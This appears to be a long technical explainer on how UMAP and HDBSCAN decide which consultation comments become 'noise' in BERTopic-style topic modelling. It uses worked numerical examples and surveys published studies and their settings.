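umap-learn's *Using UMAP for Clustering* demonstrates the effect on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The first run reduced the images to 50 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The second used UMAP with 30 neighbours to reduce them to two dimensions. HDBSCAN had the same settings both times, with a min_cluster_size of 500.

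| | After PCA | After UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images in a cluster | 17.1% | 99.2% |
| Images labelled noise | 58,043 | 585 |
| Adjusted Rand index, clustered images only | 0.998 | 0.932 |
| Adjusted Rand index, all images | 0.054 | 0.924 |

UMAP brought more than 57,000 additional images into clusters, with somewhat more mistakes among the clustered images. This suggests that running UMAP first generally makes a dialect comment less likely to be labelled as noise.

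However, the comparison exaggerates UMAP's contribution, because the number of dimensions also changed from 50 to two. According to the documentation, PCA would lose too much information with so few dimensions, but the demonstration doesn't include a run with PCA reduced to two. Digits are also an easy case, with ten fairly distinct shapes and thousands of examples of each, while comments on one consultation question overlap much more.

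The gains from UMAP can be much smaller on other data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) compared clustering with and without UMAP on the internal signals of DeepRx, a neural network for radio receivers. With UMAP, about 24,000 samples fell into 1,176 clusters that had no clear physical meaning. Without it, about 19,000 fell into 139 clusters that were easier to interpret. In this case, UMAP lowered the share of samples labelled as noise but did not produce a better grouping.

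### False tears and lost density

The DeepRx researchers suspect that UMAP tore continuous regions apart. umap-learn's clustering guide also warns that UMAP can create false tears, which produce more and smaller clusters than the data support.

Herrmann and colleagues use six points to show how an edge can disappear. The points form two groups of three, and the closest pair across the groups is 0.75 apart. The edge between that pair has a weight of 0.90 with $k = 6$ and 0.58 with $k = 3$. With $k = 2$ the edge is gone, although the distance is the same. In another test, UMAP broke apart a narrow bridge of points between two clusters with 15 neighbours and even with 505.

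An analyst may want the two clusters separated. But if the points on the bridge are comments about both buses and potholes, each may land on one side, and the map no longer shows that the comment was about both. UMAP could also tear a single topic, separating a few unusually worded bus complaints from the rest. Those complaints might then form their own small cluster, or be too few to form one.

Small collections need particular care. McInnes and colleagues warn that UMAP can find structure in random noise and that its approximations can give poor results with fewer than 500 points. A local consultation may well have fewer comments than that.

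umap-learn's *Frequently Asked Questions* also warns that UMAP "does not preserve density well", because it assumes that the data are evenly spread. The earlier table shows why. Neighbours at distances of 0.20 to 0.35 and 0.40 to 0.49 receive nearly the same weights, so the weights give UMAP little basis for placing the second set farther away. HDBSCAN then measures density in UMAP's output, where many of the original differences are gone.

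A noise label therefore doesn't mean that a comment was unusually isolated in the embedding. UMAP may place a comment with distant neighbours in the middle of a cluster, and it may put an ordinary comment in a gap that it created. An analyst who wants to find isolated comments should also measure each comment's distance to its neighbours in the original embedding.

UMAP preserves some outliers, though. umap-learn's tutorial *Outlier detection using UMAP* picks the 100 most unusual MNIST digits, first from the original pixels and then from the UMAP map, using a method that compares each point's density with that of its neighbours. The digits from the map looked stranger to the tutorial's writer, with very thick or thin lines and distorted shapes. This is weak evidence, because the writer judged the images by eye and the method had to return 100 images each time, but it suggests that UMAP changes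 which points stand out rather than hiding all of them.

### Settings that keep outliers apart

The same tutorial lowers a setting called set_op_mix_ratio, which controls how UMAP merges the two weights of an edge. At the default of 1.0, UMAP uses the union, $a + b - ab$. At 0.0 it uses the intersection, $ab$, which is zero unless each point is on the other's list. For a ratio $r$ in between, the merged weight is

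$$r(a + b - ab) + (1 - r)ab.$$

The tutorial sets $r$ to 0.25, which lowers the weight of the dialect comment's strongest edge, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, from 1 to 0.25. Two standard comments that are each other's nearest neighbours keep a weight of 1. The change therefore mainly weakens one-way links, which the dialect comment depends on. On the digits, it made odd line widths and corrupted images stand out more clearly, but the map as a whole became less well structured.

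With a pure intersection, a comment that is in no other comment's neighbour list loses every edge. *Clustering with UMAP* (2021) addresses this problem in graphs that keep only mutual neighbours, which often contain isolated points and disconnected pieces. Its simplest remedy reconnects each isolated point to its original nearest neighbour. This would restore one of the dialect comment's four edges, while the default union would have kept them all.

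UMAP can also remove long edges. The documentation's FAQ describes points that are as far as possible from everything else, for example because they share no features with any other point. All their neighbours are equally distant, so UMAP links them at full strength to a random selection, and enough such points can pull unrelated groups together. The setting disconnection_distance removes edges at or above a chosen length. The default cutoff for cosine distance is the largest possible value, far above the 0.40 of a dialect comment. If an analyst sets the cutoff much lower, a comment may lose all its edges, and the layout then pushes it away from the other points. The package can list these disconnected comments for the analyst to read.

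densMAP, a variant of UMAP, is meant to restore the lost density. Narayan, Berger and Cho developed it for maps of single cells, because t-SNE and UMAP gave dense groups of cells more space than their diversity justified. By default, during the last 30% of the layout steps, densMAP also adjusts the map so that points with sparse surroundings in the original data tend to have sparse surroundings on the map. The setting dens_lambda, 2.0 by default, controls the weight of this adjustment.

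umap-learn's *Better Preserving Local Density with DensMAP* reports that raising dens_lambda to 5.0 on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of clothing, shoes and bags, produced a soft halo of points around the edges. These points probably came from very sparse regions. In *Leopold*, James Melville, one of UMAP's authors, reports a more extreme case in which densMAP placed one of 1,000 artificial points far from all the others. He suspects that densMAP's estimates of sparseness may be unreliable at the edge of the data.

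For a consultation, densMAP would probably make dialect comments with distant neighbours easier to spot, but also make HDBSCAN more likely to label them as noise. A team that wants each comment counted under its topic has reason to prefer ordinary UMAP, even though its map shows less accurately how isolated some comments were.

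## How HDBSCAN decides that a comment is noise

HDBSCAN works through all the distances in UMAP's output from large to small, records which groups separate and how long each lasts, and selects the most persistent groups. It labels comments outside those groups as noise, rather than using a fixed distance cutoff. A dialect comment's label can therefore depend on how the standard comments split into groups.

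Campello, Moulavi and Sander introduced HDBSCAN in *Density-Based Clustering Based on Hierarchical Density Estimates* (2013). Older methods such as DBSCAN apply one density threshold to a whole collection. A threshold strict enough to separate two dense topics about buses might break up a looser group of comments about libraries. HDBSCAN can select each cluster at its own density.

### Distances that depend on density

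The first step measures how crowded the area around each comment is. A comment's core distance is the distance to its $m$-th nearest neighbour, where $m$ is the setting min_samples. With min_samples at 3, a bus complaint whose nearest neighbours lie 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 away has a core distance of 0.2. HDBSCAN then replaces the distance $d(a,b)$ between any two comments with their mutual reachability distance:

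$$d_{\text{mreach}}(a,b) = \max\{\text{core}(a),\ \text{core}(b),\ d(a,b)\}$$

HDBSCAN keeps the distances between comments in crowded areas about the same. It treats a comment in a sparse area as at least its core distance away from every other comment, including its nearest neighbour. Suppose two Scots complaints are 0.1 apart and every other comment is at least 1.1 from both. With min_samples set to 3, HDBSCAN treats the two complaints as at least 1.1 apart.

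According to the documentation of hdbscan, the Python package that BERTopic uses by default, this step prevents a single stray point between two groups from linking them into one. The drawback is that a comment with one or two close neighbours can still be labelled noise if min_samples is higher than that.

Sources differ on whether a comment counts as its own neighbour. Campello and colleagues count it, and hdbscan's *API Reference* describes min_samples the same way. But the package's code, in McInnes, Astels and Healy's *Source code for hdbscan.hdbscan_*, requests min_samples + 1 neighbours including the comment itself, so a value of 3 means the third nearest other comment. This difference of one changes a result in the example below.

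### The tree of clusters

Suppose HDBSCAN linked every pair of comments and then removed the links in order of mutual reachability distance, longest first. All the comments would be connected at first, but groups and single comments would separate as links were removed. The order of these separations gives a tree.

A set of 3,000 comments has about 4.5 million pairs, so instead of using them all, the algorithm works with a minimum spanning tree. This is the set of 2,999 links that connects all the comments with the smallest total length. Removing its links in the same order produces the same groups.

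Most splits separate only one or two comments from a group, and HDBSCAN doesn't treat these as new clusters. Each time a group splits in two, HDBSCAN compares the size of each part with min_cluster_size. If both parts are large enough, the old cluster ends and two new ones begin. If only one is large enough, it continues as the same cluster, and the comments in the smaller part drop out of it. If both are too small, the cluster ends and all its remaining comments drop out together.

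The resulting condensed tree records which cluster each comment fell out of and at what distance.

### Which clusters HDBSCAN selects

The condensed tree usually contains clusters within clusters. For example, a transport cluster may split into one about late buses and another about missing shelters. A comment can't be labelled with both the larger and the smaller cluster, so HDBSCAN needs a way to compare them.

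It measures density as $\lambda = 1/\text{distance}$, so $\lambda$ rises as the distance falls. The stability of a cluster $C$ is

$$S(C) = \sum_{p \in C} (\lambda_p - \lambda_{\text{birth}}),$$

where $\lambda_{\text{birth}}$ is the level at which the cluster forms and $\lambda_p$ the level at which comment $p$ leaves it, either by falling out or because the cluster splits. A comment that joins at a distance of 0.8 and leaves at 0.2 adds $5 - 1.25 = 3.75$. Clusters gain stability by having many members and by holding them over a wide range of densities.

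The default selection method, excess of mass, works upwards from the smallest clusters. It keeps a cluster if its stability is higher than the total stability of the best selection among the clusters inside it, and otherwise keeps that selection. Campello and colleagues show that this gives the highest total stability of any selection without nested clusters.

The alternative is leaf selection, which keeps only the clusters that don't split any further. The hdbscan parameter guide recommends it for users who want small, homogeneous clusters, because excess of mass tends to pick one or two large clusters and a few small ones. *Significance Mode Analysis (SigMA) for hierarchical structures* (2022), a paper on finding groups of stars, reports that excess of mass tends to produce clusters that are too large, and that leaf selection is highly sensitive to random variations in density. For someone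 who writes in dialect, a cluster that is too large may be preferable, because it can include comments that smaller clusters leave out.

By default, HDBSCAN can't select the root of the tree, which contains all the comments, because excess of mass might otherwise select it too often. If the comments never divide into two groups of at least min_cluster_size, every comment therefore becomes noise. This could happen in a small consultation where everyone writes about the same bus.

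The setting allow_single_cluster lets HDBSCAN select the root as a cluster, but this may not help unusual comments. In scikit-learn's code (Debian's *_tree.pyx*), comments that drop out before the highest density level still become noise unless the user also sets a distance threshold.

### Noise and weak membership

Once HDBSCAN has selected its clusters, it labels a comment as noise if the comment had already fallen out of the tree when those clusters formed. A comment that falls out of a selected cluster later keeps that cluster's label.

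HDBSCAN also gives each comment a membership strength from 0 to 1. The textbook chapter *HDBSCAN*, written for the mapping program GeoDa, defines it as

$$\text{strength}(p) = \frac{\lambda_p}{\lambda_{\text{max}}},$$

where $\lambda_{\text{max}}$ is the highest density level the cluster reaches. Comments in the densest part have a strength of 1, and noise gets 0. A comment at the edge may have a strength of only 0.15, but a report that counts labels counts it in full.

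### An example on a line

The following example uses invented positions on a line so that readers can check every distance by hand. HDBSCAN applies the same rules in five dimensions. Here, min_cluster_size is 5 and min_samples is 3.

Subtopic one has ten comments about late buses, spaced 0.1 apart from 0.0 to 0.9. Subtopic two has ten comments about missing bus shelters, spaced the same way from 1.7 to 2.6. Some residents also complain about the shelters in dialect, and their comments start at 3.7, also 0.1 apart. The gap between the two subtopics is 0.8, and the gap between subtopic two and the dialect comments is 1.1. In each subtopic, the two end comments have a core distance of 0.3 and the other eight have 0.2.

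When there are only three dialect comments, each has two dialect neighbours, and its third nearest neighbour is the standard comment at 2.6, so the core distances are 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. As the distance falls, the dialect comments drop out one at a time, the last at 1.1. The remaining twenty comments split into the two subtopics at 0.8. HDBSCAN selects both subtopics and labels the three dialect comments as noise because they dropped out before the split.

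A fourth dialect comment makes the group much denser. Each member now has three dialect neighbours, so the core distances fall to between 0.2 and 0.3, the same as in the subtopics. The four separate from the rest as a group when the distance falls to 1.1. Because four is below min_cluster_size, HDBSCAN labels them as noise too.

With five, the separation at 1.1 produces a new cluster. No comment is dropped, but the complaints about shelters are now split between two clusters, and a report that lists the two clusters separately will understate how common the complaint is.

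If min_samples rises to 5, these five comments become noise again. Each has only four dialect neighbours, so its fifth nearest neighbour is a standard comment at least 1.1 away, and the five drop out one by one. The same happens by default when the user sets only min_cluster_size to 5, because hdbscan then gives min_samples the same value. An isolated group would need six comments to form a cluster. If hdbscan counted the comment itself, as Campello and colleagues do, the core distance would be the distance to the fourth nearest other comment, and the five would form a cluster.

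PLSCAN, a related method, doesn't need a minimum cluster size, but its min_samples setting involves a similar trade-off. According to fast-plscan's *Cluster selection strategies*, raising min_samples makes clusters smaller and leaves more points as noise, while very low values can make clusters too sensitive to local changes in density.

### How other comments change the label

Suppose min_samples is 3 again and the gap between the subtopics widens from 0.8 to 1.5, moving everything to the right of the gap by 0.7. The dialect comments are still 1.1 from subtopic two and 0.1 from one another.

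The first separation now happens at 1.5, between subtopic one and everything else. Subtopic two forms at that point with the dialect comments still in it. Three dialect comments fall out later, at 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1, but they keep the label because HDBSCAN selects this cluster. The densest comments in subtopic two stay until 0.2, where $\lambda$ is 5, so the dialect comment nearest to them has a strength of

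$$\frac{1/1.1}{1/0.2} \approx 0.18.$$

The other two have strengths of about 0.17 and 0.15.

| Dialect comments | Gap of 0.8 between subtopics | Gap of 1.5 between subtopics |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Noise | In subtopic two, strength 0.15 to 0.18 |
| Four | Noise | In subtopic two, strength 0.18 |
| Five | Separate cluster | Separate cluster |

When the gap is 1.5, adding a fifth dialect comment lowers the count for subtopic two from 14 to 10, even though one more person has complained about shelters.

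The cluster selection method can also affect which comments are noise. For example, we can take the earlier case with three dialect comments and a gap of 0.8, and add ten comments about parks 5.0 to the left of subtopic one. All the comments about buses and shelters now form a transport cluster at a distance of 5.0, which includes the dialect comments. This cluster has a stability of about 23, but its two subtopics have a combined stability of about 68, so HDBSCAN selects the subtopics and the dialect comments remain noise.

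If the gap between the subtopics shrinks to 0.4, the transport cluster lasts longer before it splits. Its stability rises to about 48, while the subtopics' combined stability falls to about 43, so excess of mass selects the whole transport cluster. The three dialect comments then keep its label, with membership strengths of about 0.31 to 0.36. Leaf selection would choose the subtopics at either gap size and leave the dialect comments as noise.

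The dialect comments kept the same distances from one another and from their nearest standard neighbours throughout these changes. Their labels changed with how many of them there were, the settings and how the other comments divided. Since UMAP's coordinates also vary between runs, a comment near one of these thresholds may switch between noise and a cluster even when the text and settings stay the same.

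The share of documents that HDBSCAN labels as noise can vary widely between collections. Campello and colleagues clustered three text collections by cosine distance, without UMAP, keeping both settings at 4. HDBSCAN put 98% and 94% of the documents in clusters in two of them, but only 48% in the third. The first two each had 253 articles, represented numerically in different ways, and the third had 945. All three had five known classes, so the number of classes doesn't explain the difference.

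### Why repetition produces firm clusters

Because $\lambda$ is the reciprocal of distance, very small distances have a large effect on stability. Suppose a cluster forms at a distance of 1.1. An individually worded comment that stays in the cluster until the distance falls to 0.2 adds $5 - 0.91 = 4.09$ to its stability. A lightly edited campaign letter that stays until 0.02 adds $50 - 0.91 = 49.09$, twelve times as much.

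Exact copies of a letter are an extreme case. If more than min_samples copies share one position, their core distance is zero, and the code sets $\lambda$ to infinity. A cluster of at least min_cluster_size copies then has infinite stability, so HDBSCAN won't select a larger cluster with finite stability over it.

This can push other comments into noise. In the example with a gap of 1.5, three dialect comments belong to subtopic two. If five copies of one letter at 2.4 and five of another at 3.3 replace the ten standard comments in that subtopic, the dialect comments are still 1.1 from the nearest standard comment. But subtopic two now splits at 0.9 into two clusters of identical letters, and HDBSCAN selects these instead of the whole subtopic. The dialect comments become noise because they fell out of the subtopic before it split.

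If a cluster reaches infinite density without splitting, the individually worded comments in it keep their label, but the code divides their finite $\lambda$ by infinity, which gives them a membership strength of 0, the same as noise. This is less likely after UMAP because copies usually get slightly different coordinates, which makes their density very high but finite.

Comments written in dialect can form a firm cluster. Fifty copies of one letter in Scots would be as dense as fifty copies of one in standard English. But if fifty Scots speakers each chose their own words and spellings, their comments might not form any cluster, even if they all made the same complaint.

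Copied letters are common in US consultations on proposed regulations. *DOCKET* (2026) grouped near-identical texts among 10.79 million comments. The 424 groups with at least 1,000 members contained 20.3% of all comments, or about 2.2 million. Most groups (98.7%) consisted of a single comment. In a collection of 1,260 comments, *When Models Disagree* (2026) found 475 near-duplicates of nine campaign templates.

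Jeff Kao's *More than a million pro-repeal net neutrality comments were likely faked* (2017) deliberately used this property of HDBSCAN. It analyzed comments on a plan to repeal US rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. The Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million of these comments in 2017. Kao first removed exact duplicates, which left 2,955,182 different texts. Many of these were still campaign letters with small changes. In one campaign, a program had swapped in synonyms to produce 1.3 million letters that looked individually written.

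Kao represented each text by the average of its word vectors and removed the most obvious clusters, leaving about two million texts. He then ran HDBSCAN on a sample of 100,000 and assigned the remaining texts either to the resulting clusters or to the outliers. Fewer than 800,000 texts were outliers, and Kao treated these as the public's own words. In a random sample of 1,000 of these outliers, he found only three that clearly supported repeal.

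Singel (2018), in *Filtering Out the Bots*, used the 800,000 comments outside every cluster to report what Americans thought, and matched 646,041 of them to congressional districts. These outliers were the comments worth reading, but the method does not guarantee that each was unique in content. The sample contained about one in twenty of the remaining texts, so a group of 60 similar comments would have had about three members in it, probably too few to form a cluster.

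Repetition can also come from the software. nishio describes maps from Talk to the City with small islands far from the other opinions. Many of the points on these islands duplicated the example opinions in the LLM's prompt. nishio suspects that the LLM sometimes returned an example when it found no opinion in a comment, and that UMAP then treated the many near-identical points as a dense cluster.

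UMAP's neighbour lists may explain the islands. With n_neighbors at 15, more than 15 copies of a text can fill each other's lists, leaving the copies with no links of their own to other opinions. The islands looked like distinct groups of opinion, although no participant had written the repeated texts.

nishio recommends correcting the instructions and removing duplicates immediately after the extraction. Removing duplicates also prevents campaign letters from dominating the densities, but the analyst needs to record how many copies there were. Otherwise, 500 people who sent the same letter count as one comment, and if nobody else wrote anything similar, HDBSCAN may label that comment noise.

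## How many comments are labelled noise, and how the settings change it

In published studies, HDBSCAN has labelled anywhere from under 10% to 90% of text documents as noise. The share depends partly on the texts and partly on settings that many analysts leave at their defaults.

### Student comments on university courses

De Groot, Aliannejadi and Haas (2022), in *Experiments on Generalizability of BERTopic on Multi-Domain Short Text*, applied BERTopic to 62,522 comments from student course evaluations, which closely resemble consultation responses. The students came from five faculties, and the median comment had 14 to 20 words, depending on the faculty. HDBSCAN labelled about 74% of the comments as noise, or about 46,000 if that share applies to the whole collection. De Groot and colleagues concluded that HDBSCAN was inappropriate for course evaluations, "in which every response matters".

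They also ran BERTopic with k-means, which puts every comment in a cluster, and tried LDA, an older method that infers topics from words that occur together. The scores below are averages over models with 5 to 30 topics, each run three times. Coherence can range from -1 to 1 and diversity from 0 to 1.

| Method | Comments left out | Topic coherence | Topic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTopic with HDBSCAN | About 74% | 0.091 | 0.880 |
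| BERTopic with k-means | None | 0.033 | 0.571 |
| LDA | None | 0.031 | 0.718 |

HDBSCAN scores much better on both measures, but the comparison favours it because its topics had to describe only the quarter of the comments that it kept, while the k-means topics also had to cover the vague and mixed ones. Running k-means on that same quarter would have made the comparison fairer. De Groot and colleagues acknowledge the problem and list the lack of a score that accounts for outliers as a limitation.

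In a second experiment, on newsgroup posts, HDBSCAN also lost its advantage in coherence when the texts were short. On posts of 60 to 100 words, HDBSCAN had a coherence score of 0.080 and k-means 0.058. On posts with a median of 16 words, the same as the student comments, HDBSCAN fell to -0.065 and k-means to -0.023. The paper doesn't give the noise share for either length.

Students in different faculties tended to use different words for the same thing, such as "tutorial", "class" or "seminar", and this had no effect on the topics BERTopic found. That is reassuring for ordinary differences in vocabulary, because an embedding model has seen all three words many times in similar sentences, but it is weaker evidence about a spelling like "disnae". De Groot and colleagues also didn't check whose comments were missing from the topics, so one faculty may have lost more comments to noise than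 another.

The paper doesn't state the settings or confirm that the BERTopic runs included UMAP, so we can't tell how much of the 74% came from the comments and how much from the configuration.

### Noise shares in other collections

Most later studies report lower shares, on a wide variety of texts:

- Dhanapala, Daishika and colleagues (2026), in *Trilingual Topic Modeling of Sri Lankan Parliamentary Debates*, clustered speeches in Sinhala, Tamil and English.
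- Saleth, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *German parties shifted towards intuition-based rhetoric after the far right's parliamentary breakthrough*, used BERTopic on parliamentary speeches and on politicians' tweets.
- Candellone, Babul and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Ties Highlight Hidden Extremes in Social Media Polarization*, grouped short summaries of news stories from Menéame, a Spanish site where users post and vote on links.
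- Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation*, grouped posts about the annotation system of Weibo, a Chinese social network.
- Egger (2026), in *TriTopic*, ran BERTopic on four standard test collections to compare it with a new method of Egger's own.
- Gao, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Discourse Profiles in Climate Misinformation Discourse*, tried HDBSCAN on TikTok comments about climate change.

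| Collection | Documents | UMAP | Reported settings | Noise share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok comments | 116,256 | Not mentioned | None | 90.2% |
| Student course comments | 62,522 | Not stated | None | About 74% |
| German politicians' tweets | 499,999 | Yes | BERTopic defaults, minimum cluster of 50 | 50.8% |
| German parliamentary speeches | 56,213 | Yes | BERTopic defaults, minimum cluster of 50 | 42.9% |
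| Sri Lankan speeches, labelled subset | 288 | Yes | 15 neighbours, 5 dimensions | 41.7% |
| Sri Lankan speeches, all | 19,553 | Yes | 15 neighbours, 5 dimensions | 35.4% |
| Menéame story summaries | 55,516 | Yes | 50 neighbours, 75 dimensions, minimum cluster of 50 | 30.0% |
| Weibo posts | 291 | Yes | 15 neighbours, 5 dimensions, minimum cluster of 12 | 24.7% |
| Four test collections | 1,225 to 2,000 each | Yes | Several numbers of topics | 18.8% on average |

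The Menéame figure is approximate because Candellone and colleagues list 16,633 outliers and 38,883 clustered texts, which add up to more than the 47,887 stories they collected.

The highest noise share comes from the one run that apparently clustered the full embeddings without UMAP. It matches the share in nishio's run, which also skipped UMAP. In the TikTok data, HDBSCAN found only six clusters, and nearly all the comments it kept belonged to two of the six types of discourse that Gao and colleagues had identified by a different method. But skipping UMAP doesn't always produce a high noise share, since the share was low in two of Campello and colleagues' text collections.

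Gao and colleagues used k-means for their main analysis, then set aside seven of the 21 clusters as noise or low in signal. Several of these consisted of emojis, user names or "Thank you!", while another contained expressions of shared anxiety, such as "I'm so sad and afraid". A team can therefore lose comments after clustering as well as during it, although in this case readers can see which groups were removed.

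Short texts seem more likely to be labelled noise, but the evidence is indirect. The best comparison is between the two German collections, because Saleth and colleagues used the same embedding model and minimum cluster size for both. The noise share was eight percentage points higher for tweets than for speeches. Length is only one possible reason, because the tweets also included small talk about food, weather and sleep, and there were nine times as many tweets as speeches.

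The Weibo posts were short too, but only a quarter of them became noise. Before clustering, three researchers read 1,100 candidate posts and kept the 291 that were relevant and not duplicates. They also removed very short texts. A council that clusters every comment it receives will probably see a higher share of noise.

Egger's test collections are also easier than a consultation, since each document has a known category. Still, the share labelled noise varied from 8.6% for BBC News to 27.8% for AG News, and both consist of news articles, so a team can't predict its own share from the type of text alone. The share was 23.5% for newsgroup posts and 15.1% for scientific abstracts.

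A low share of noise isn't necessarily a good result either. The largest topic in the German tweet sample held 104,902 tweets, about 43% of all clustered tweets, and its typical words included "merkel", "twitter", "tweet" and "interview". A tweet in that topic counts as clustered, but a reader can't tell much from the label about what the tweet's author wanted.

### The embedding model

Dhanapala and colleagues compared four multilingual embedding models and found noise shares from 0.28% to 38.63%, a wider range than most of the studies above cover between them. With the model that gave 0.28%, HDBSCAN found only three topics, which were so broad that almost every speech fell into one. The model they chose gave 89 topics and 27.57% noise.

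The paper says that these percentages come from 300 speeches, but 0.28% of 300 is less than one speech, so either the sample must have been larger or the figures contain an error. The pattern is still plausible, because models that spread texts out differently give HDBSCAN different densities.

The same team also tried combining the embeddings with a measure of word overlap, partly to recover speeches that HDBSCAN had labelled noise. Giving word overlap a weight of 15% instead raised the noise share from 35.4% to 46.0%. Word overlap would probably push dialect comments further from their topic, because it treats words like "doesn't" and "disnae" as unrelated.

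### BERTopic's defaults and 1,140 runs

Many teams never change the settings, or at least don't report them. In *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models*, Compton (2025) searched a sample of papers on topic models and found HDBSCAN in 74% of them, but min_cluster_size and n_neighbors in only 9% each. The table gives BERTopic's current defaults beside the values Candellone and colleagues chose.

| Setting | BERTopic default | Menéame study |
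|---|---|---|
| n_neighbors | 15 | 50 |
| Output dimensions | 5 | 75 |
| min_cluster_size | 10 | 50 |
| min_samples | Same as min_cluster_size | 1 |
| cluster_selection_epsilon | 0 | 0.000003 |

BERTopic also uses excess of mass by default and does not fix UMAP's random seed. Its min_topic_size parameter sets HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size.

Compton ran BERTopic 1,140 times on two collections of sentences, choosing the settings at random within a range. In the larger collection, the number of sentences labelled noise varied from 41,846 to 62,180, with a mean of about 56,300. The highest count was 49% above the lowest, although the text was the same each time. Compton doesn't give the total number of sentences, so the share labelled noise is unknown. The full range may be wider, because Compton did not store runs with fewer than 20 topics, and a run with a few huge topics can label very few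 sentences as noise.

Compton argues that reducing noise mainly adds sentences to the largest topics. If so, an unusual comment that escapes the noise label may end up in a catch-all topic. The data are mixed, though. The correlation between noise and unequal topic sizes was 0.57 in the larger collection and -0.55 in the smaller one.

### Settings that change the map

Raising n_neighbors makes it harder for a small dialect group to form its own island. In the earlier example of eight dialect complaints about buses, standard comments got only about 1% of the weight on each complaint's list of 15 neighbours. With 50 neighbours, as in the Menéame study, each list includes 43 standard comments and the other seven dialect ones. If the standard comments are between 0.50 and 0.70 away, they get about 15% of the weight, which makes UMAP more likely to place the dialect comments near them.

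That calculation concerns the map, and the number of comments labelled noise could rise or fall. Comments drawn closer to the standard group may join its cluster, or they may stop at its edge and become noise because they no longer form a cluster of their own. None of these studies reports the noise share for different values of n_neighbors with everything else held constant.

UMAP has more room to keep comments apart when it outputs more dimensions. In two dimensions, it may have to place a bus complaint written in dialect among the other bus complaints. With more dimensions, the complaint can stay close to the others in most directions and differ in one. HDBSCAN is then more likely to find a dialect cluster, but also more likely to find lone comments in sparse areas and label them noise.

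Candellone and colleagues used 75 dimensions, about a tenth of the original 768, and still had only 30% noise. But they also lowered min_samples to 1, which tends to reduce noise, so we can't tell from their result how the extra dimensions affected it.

The random seed also changes UMAP's result. Lin and colleagues ran each candidate setting with six seeds. For the setting they chose, the median adjusted Rand index between two runs was 0.735. Egger gives a similar figure, about 0.72, for standard methods of this kind. Egger also scored how well the topics matched the known categories, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of this score was 0.026 for BERTopic and 0.007 for TriTopic.

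The match with the categories thus changed little on average, even though the groupings differed noticeably from run to run. Neither study counts the documents that moved between noise and a cluster. Two runs could both label 40% of comments as noise but leave out partly different people. An analyst can check this by running the sequence with, say, twenty seeds and recording how often each comment becomes noise. A comment that becomes noise in nine of the twenty runs is borderline, and its label in any single run depends largely on the seed.

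### Settings that change the clusters

With BERTopic's defaults, an isolated dialect group needs at least 11 comments to become a cluster, just as it needed six in the worked example on a line, where both settings were 5. If a team raises the minimum cluster size to get fewer, broader topics, this threshold rises too, unless the team sets min_samples separately.

Clustering only a sample also raises the threshold. Saleth and colleagues fitted their tweet topics on about one ninth of 4.5 million tweets, with a minimum cluster size of 50. A distinctive group would have needed roughly 450 tweets in the whole collection to have 50 in the sample.

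Lin and colleagues tested ten values of min_cluster_size between 8 and 40. They had only 291 posts, so at 40 a cluster would have needed to contain about one in seven of them. They discarded any value that gave a median of fewer than five or more than 20 topics, or a median noise share above 50%, and chose 12. They do not report the noise share for each value.

A larger minimum doesn't have to mean more noise overall. If it stops a broad transport topic from splitting into late buses and missing shelters, comments at the edge of the topic may keep the broad label. Four of Compton's runs on one collection, all with n_neighbors at 5, show how hard it is to isolate the effect:

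| min_cluster_size | min_topic_size | Sentences labelled noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 6,829 |
| 20 | 35 | 7,275 |
| 10 | 50 | 7,326 |
| 25 | 35 | 7,353 |

Going from 20 to 25 added only 78 sentences, while the two runs with a min_cluster_size of 10 differ by 497. BERTopic ignores min_topic_size when the user supplies a separate HDBSCAN model. If Compton supplied one, as the two columns suggest, the difference of 497 is due to chance, and the difference of 78 could be too.

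Lowering min_samples helps a comment that has one fairly close neighbour and few others. Suppose a dialect complaint lies 0.4 from the nearest standard complaint on the map and 0.6 from the tenth nearest. With min_samples at 10, HDBSCAN treats it as at least 0.6 from every other comment. With min_samples at 1, it can stay connected until the distance threshold falls below 0.4, which may be enough to include it when the transport cluster forms. But an isolated group smaller than min_cluster_size is still labelled noise, however low min_samples is.

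The setting cluster_selection_epsilon stops HDBSCAN from selecting clusters that form only below a chosen distance. HDBSCAN instead selects the larger cluster above them in the tree. In the version of the worked example that included comments about parks, an epsilon of 1.0 would have prevented the split at 0.8 between the two bus subtopics, and all three dialect comments would have kept the transport label. The report would have been less detailed, because late buses and missing shelters would have shared a topic.

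Candellone and colleagues varied epsilon and min_samples together and compared the number of outliers, the number of topics and the coherence. They chose a min_samples of 1 and an epsilon of 0.000003 because they wanted few outliers and a reasonable number of topics. That epsilon is not a safe value to reuse, because it depends on the scale of the distances, and they had HDBSCAN measure cosine distance on UMAP's output, while BERTopic uses straight-line distance by default.

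Leaf selection should label more comments as noise than excess of mass, as it did in one version of the worked example. The Weibo study used leaf selection and had 24.7% noise, while the German speeches had 42.9% under BERTopic's defaults, which use excess of mass. The collections are too different for this to count against the expectation, but it does show that excess of mass doesn't guarantee a low share of noise. A team would have to run both methods on its own comments to find out how much the choice changes that share.

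### Why good scores can hide discarded comments

Most teams have no correct answer to compare their clusters with, so they pick the settings that give the best score. One common choice is the silhouette score. For each document, let $a$ be the average distance to the other documents in its cluster and $b$ the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

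and the average over all documents describes the whole result. A document deep inside a compact cluster scores close to 1, and one midway between two clusters scores about 0.

Comments labelled as noise belong to no cluster, so analysts often leave them out of the average score. Suppose 20 standard complaints about buses score 0.6 each and five dialect complaints score 0.1 each, giving an average of 0.50. If a stricter setting labels the five as noise, the average rises to 0.60, although the other 20 are grouped exactly as before. An automatic search for the highest average would therefore choose the stricter setting.

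Which method does better on the Sri Lankan speeches depends on the score. On the 288 speeches that people had sorted into 13 subjects, HDBSCAN had a higher silhouette than k-means (0.532 against 0.388), but k-means agreed better with the human labels (adjusted Rand index of 0.184 against 0.104). If the silhouette covered only the clustered speeches, one simple correction is to score every noise speech as 0. This lowers HDBSCAN's average to $0.583 \times 0.532 \approx 0.31$, below that of k-means.

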